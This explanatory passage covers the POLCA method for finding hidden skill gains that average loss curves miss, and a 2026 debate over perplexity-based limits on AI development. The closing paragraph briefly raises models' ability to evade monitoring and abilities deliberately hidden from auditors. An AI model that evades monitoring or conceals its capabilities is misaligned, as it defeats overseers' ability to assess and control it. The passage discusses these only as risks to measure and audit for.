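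$$L(x;\theta_{t+1}) - L(x;\theta_t) \approx \sum_e \big(e \cdot \nabla_\theta L(x;\theta_t)\big)\,\big(e \cdot (\theta_{t+1} - \theta_t)\big),$$

where each $e$ is one direction. Their method, POLCA, adds a correction for curvature. It uses the directions in which the loss curves most strongly, then groups examples whose losses change at similar times along the same direction.

The first test of POLCA used a small transformer that added three-digit numbers. Grouping the ordinary loss curves separated the digit positions but did not isolate the skill of carrying a 1. In the group with the most carries, only 51% of the examples involved one, compared with 97% when POLCA was used.

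Kangaslahti and colleagues also counted groups with a "hidden breakthrough", meaning that their progress accelerated most after step 1,000, when the ordinary loss had leveled off. These made up 36% of the POLCA groups and none of the groups based on ordinary loss. The definition is lenient, because nearly any curve has a point of greatest acceleration. The count reflects when groups changed, but not how abruptly or how much.

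In a model with 40 million parameters trained on Wikipedia, the groups matched grammatical patterns, such as predicting "to" or "from" after the first clause of a sentence. The loss for some groups fell while the loss for others rose. Along one direction in the weights, for example, it fell for noun phrases that rename the noun before them and rose for similar phrases that do not, such as items in a list. An average loss can therefore hide a change when improvements on some examples partly cancel declines on others, as well as when the skill is rare.

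Separating the examples by task reveals each jump when there are many parities to learn. If there is only one, every example depends on the same hidden set of bits, so separating the examples produces many flat curves instead of one. In that case, only splitting by direction could reveal the growth of the relevant weights.

POLCA finds changes and helps people identify them, but it can only be applied to a finished run, because it keeps only the directions along which the loss fell over all of training and groups complete curves. It also requires frequently saved copies of the model and compute-intensive curvature calculations, which is why Kangaslahti and colleagues used small models.

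### Perplexity as a yardstick for limits on AI

In late 2026, the question of what a loss can reveal became part of a debate about limits on AI. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026), the chief scientist of OpenAI, proposed that developers compare their models by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Its logarithm is the pretraining loss. He suggested shared limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, that developers would promise not to cross until they could understand and monitor AI behavior well enough.

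OpenAI also published the losses of 13 of its models on a fixed sample of its own code. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) reports that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year from February 2026. Turning a forecast in units of loss into a date therefore also requires predicting how fast the loss will fall. A fall of 0.1, the margin of error that Snell and colleagues allowed, would take four and a half years at the earlier pace and less than eight months at the later one. Snell and colleagues measured loss on different text, so the comparison is only illustrative.

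Two weeks later, Anthropic's chief science officer replied in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Kaplan agreed that loss is an excellent research tool and can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, but argued that it has three drawbacks as the basis for a limit. The Chinese news report *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (凤凰网, 2026) lists them: loss misses what models learn through reinforcement learning after pretraining, developers can make it look worse without weakening the model, and a limit on it would push developers toward more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers riskier.

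The report includes Kaplan's figures for four OpenAI models. GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss but scored 127 and 142.5 on an overall measure of capability. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but also a lower score, 137 compared with 149, so a limit on loss would have stopped the weaker model first.

These gaps differ from the hidden progress seen on a parity plateau, where the loss comes from the same training that moves the weights and eventually falls. Pretraining loss is measured before reinforcement learning begins, so it cannot reflect the effect of reinforcement learning, which may be large. Ivanov estimated in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* that, among reasoning models with public weights, capability scores at a fixed perplexity rose about half as fast as the scores of the best such models, with an uncertainty range of 35% to 75%.

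Parity bears on the narrower problem that a model's loss does not show what the model can do. Pachocki also acknowledged this problem, which Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, list as "detachment from actionable evaluations" among the four challenges in his post. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky's remark that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which loss. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), OpenAI itself expects "further transformative capabilities" at losses of about 0.68 to 0.7, but that forecast does not name them.

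The networks that learn many parities show that learning one skill can have very little effect on the average loss. If a skill matters for one token in 10,000 and learning it lowers the loss on each of those tokens by 1, the average loss falls by 0.0001. That is a hundredth of the smallest difference visible in a loss reported to two decimal places, such as 0.76. The effect could be even smaller in OpenAI's figures if the skill has little to do with code.

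Results on parity cannot show how often this matters in large models. Du and colleagues found that average loss predicted average benchmark scores well. Snell and colleagues likewise found that models of different sizes with the same loss scored about the same, even after fine-tuning. The clearest cases of a single skill improving suddenly without a visible change in average loss come from models with at most 410 million parameters and involve very simple skills. None of these studies measured what share of a frontier model's abilities, or of its dangerous ones, develops this way.

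A limit could combine loss with tests for particular abilities. Kaplan proposes also tracking a model's overall capability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much it speeds up AI research. Larsen and colleagues, who support perplexity limits as one part of a wider scheme, suggest that auditors give a model extra training to bring out abilities that a company has deliberately hidden. The extra training could also reveal an ability that is close to appearing on its own, provided the auditors know which ability to look for.
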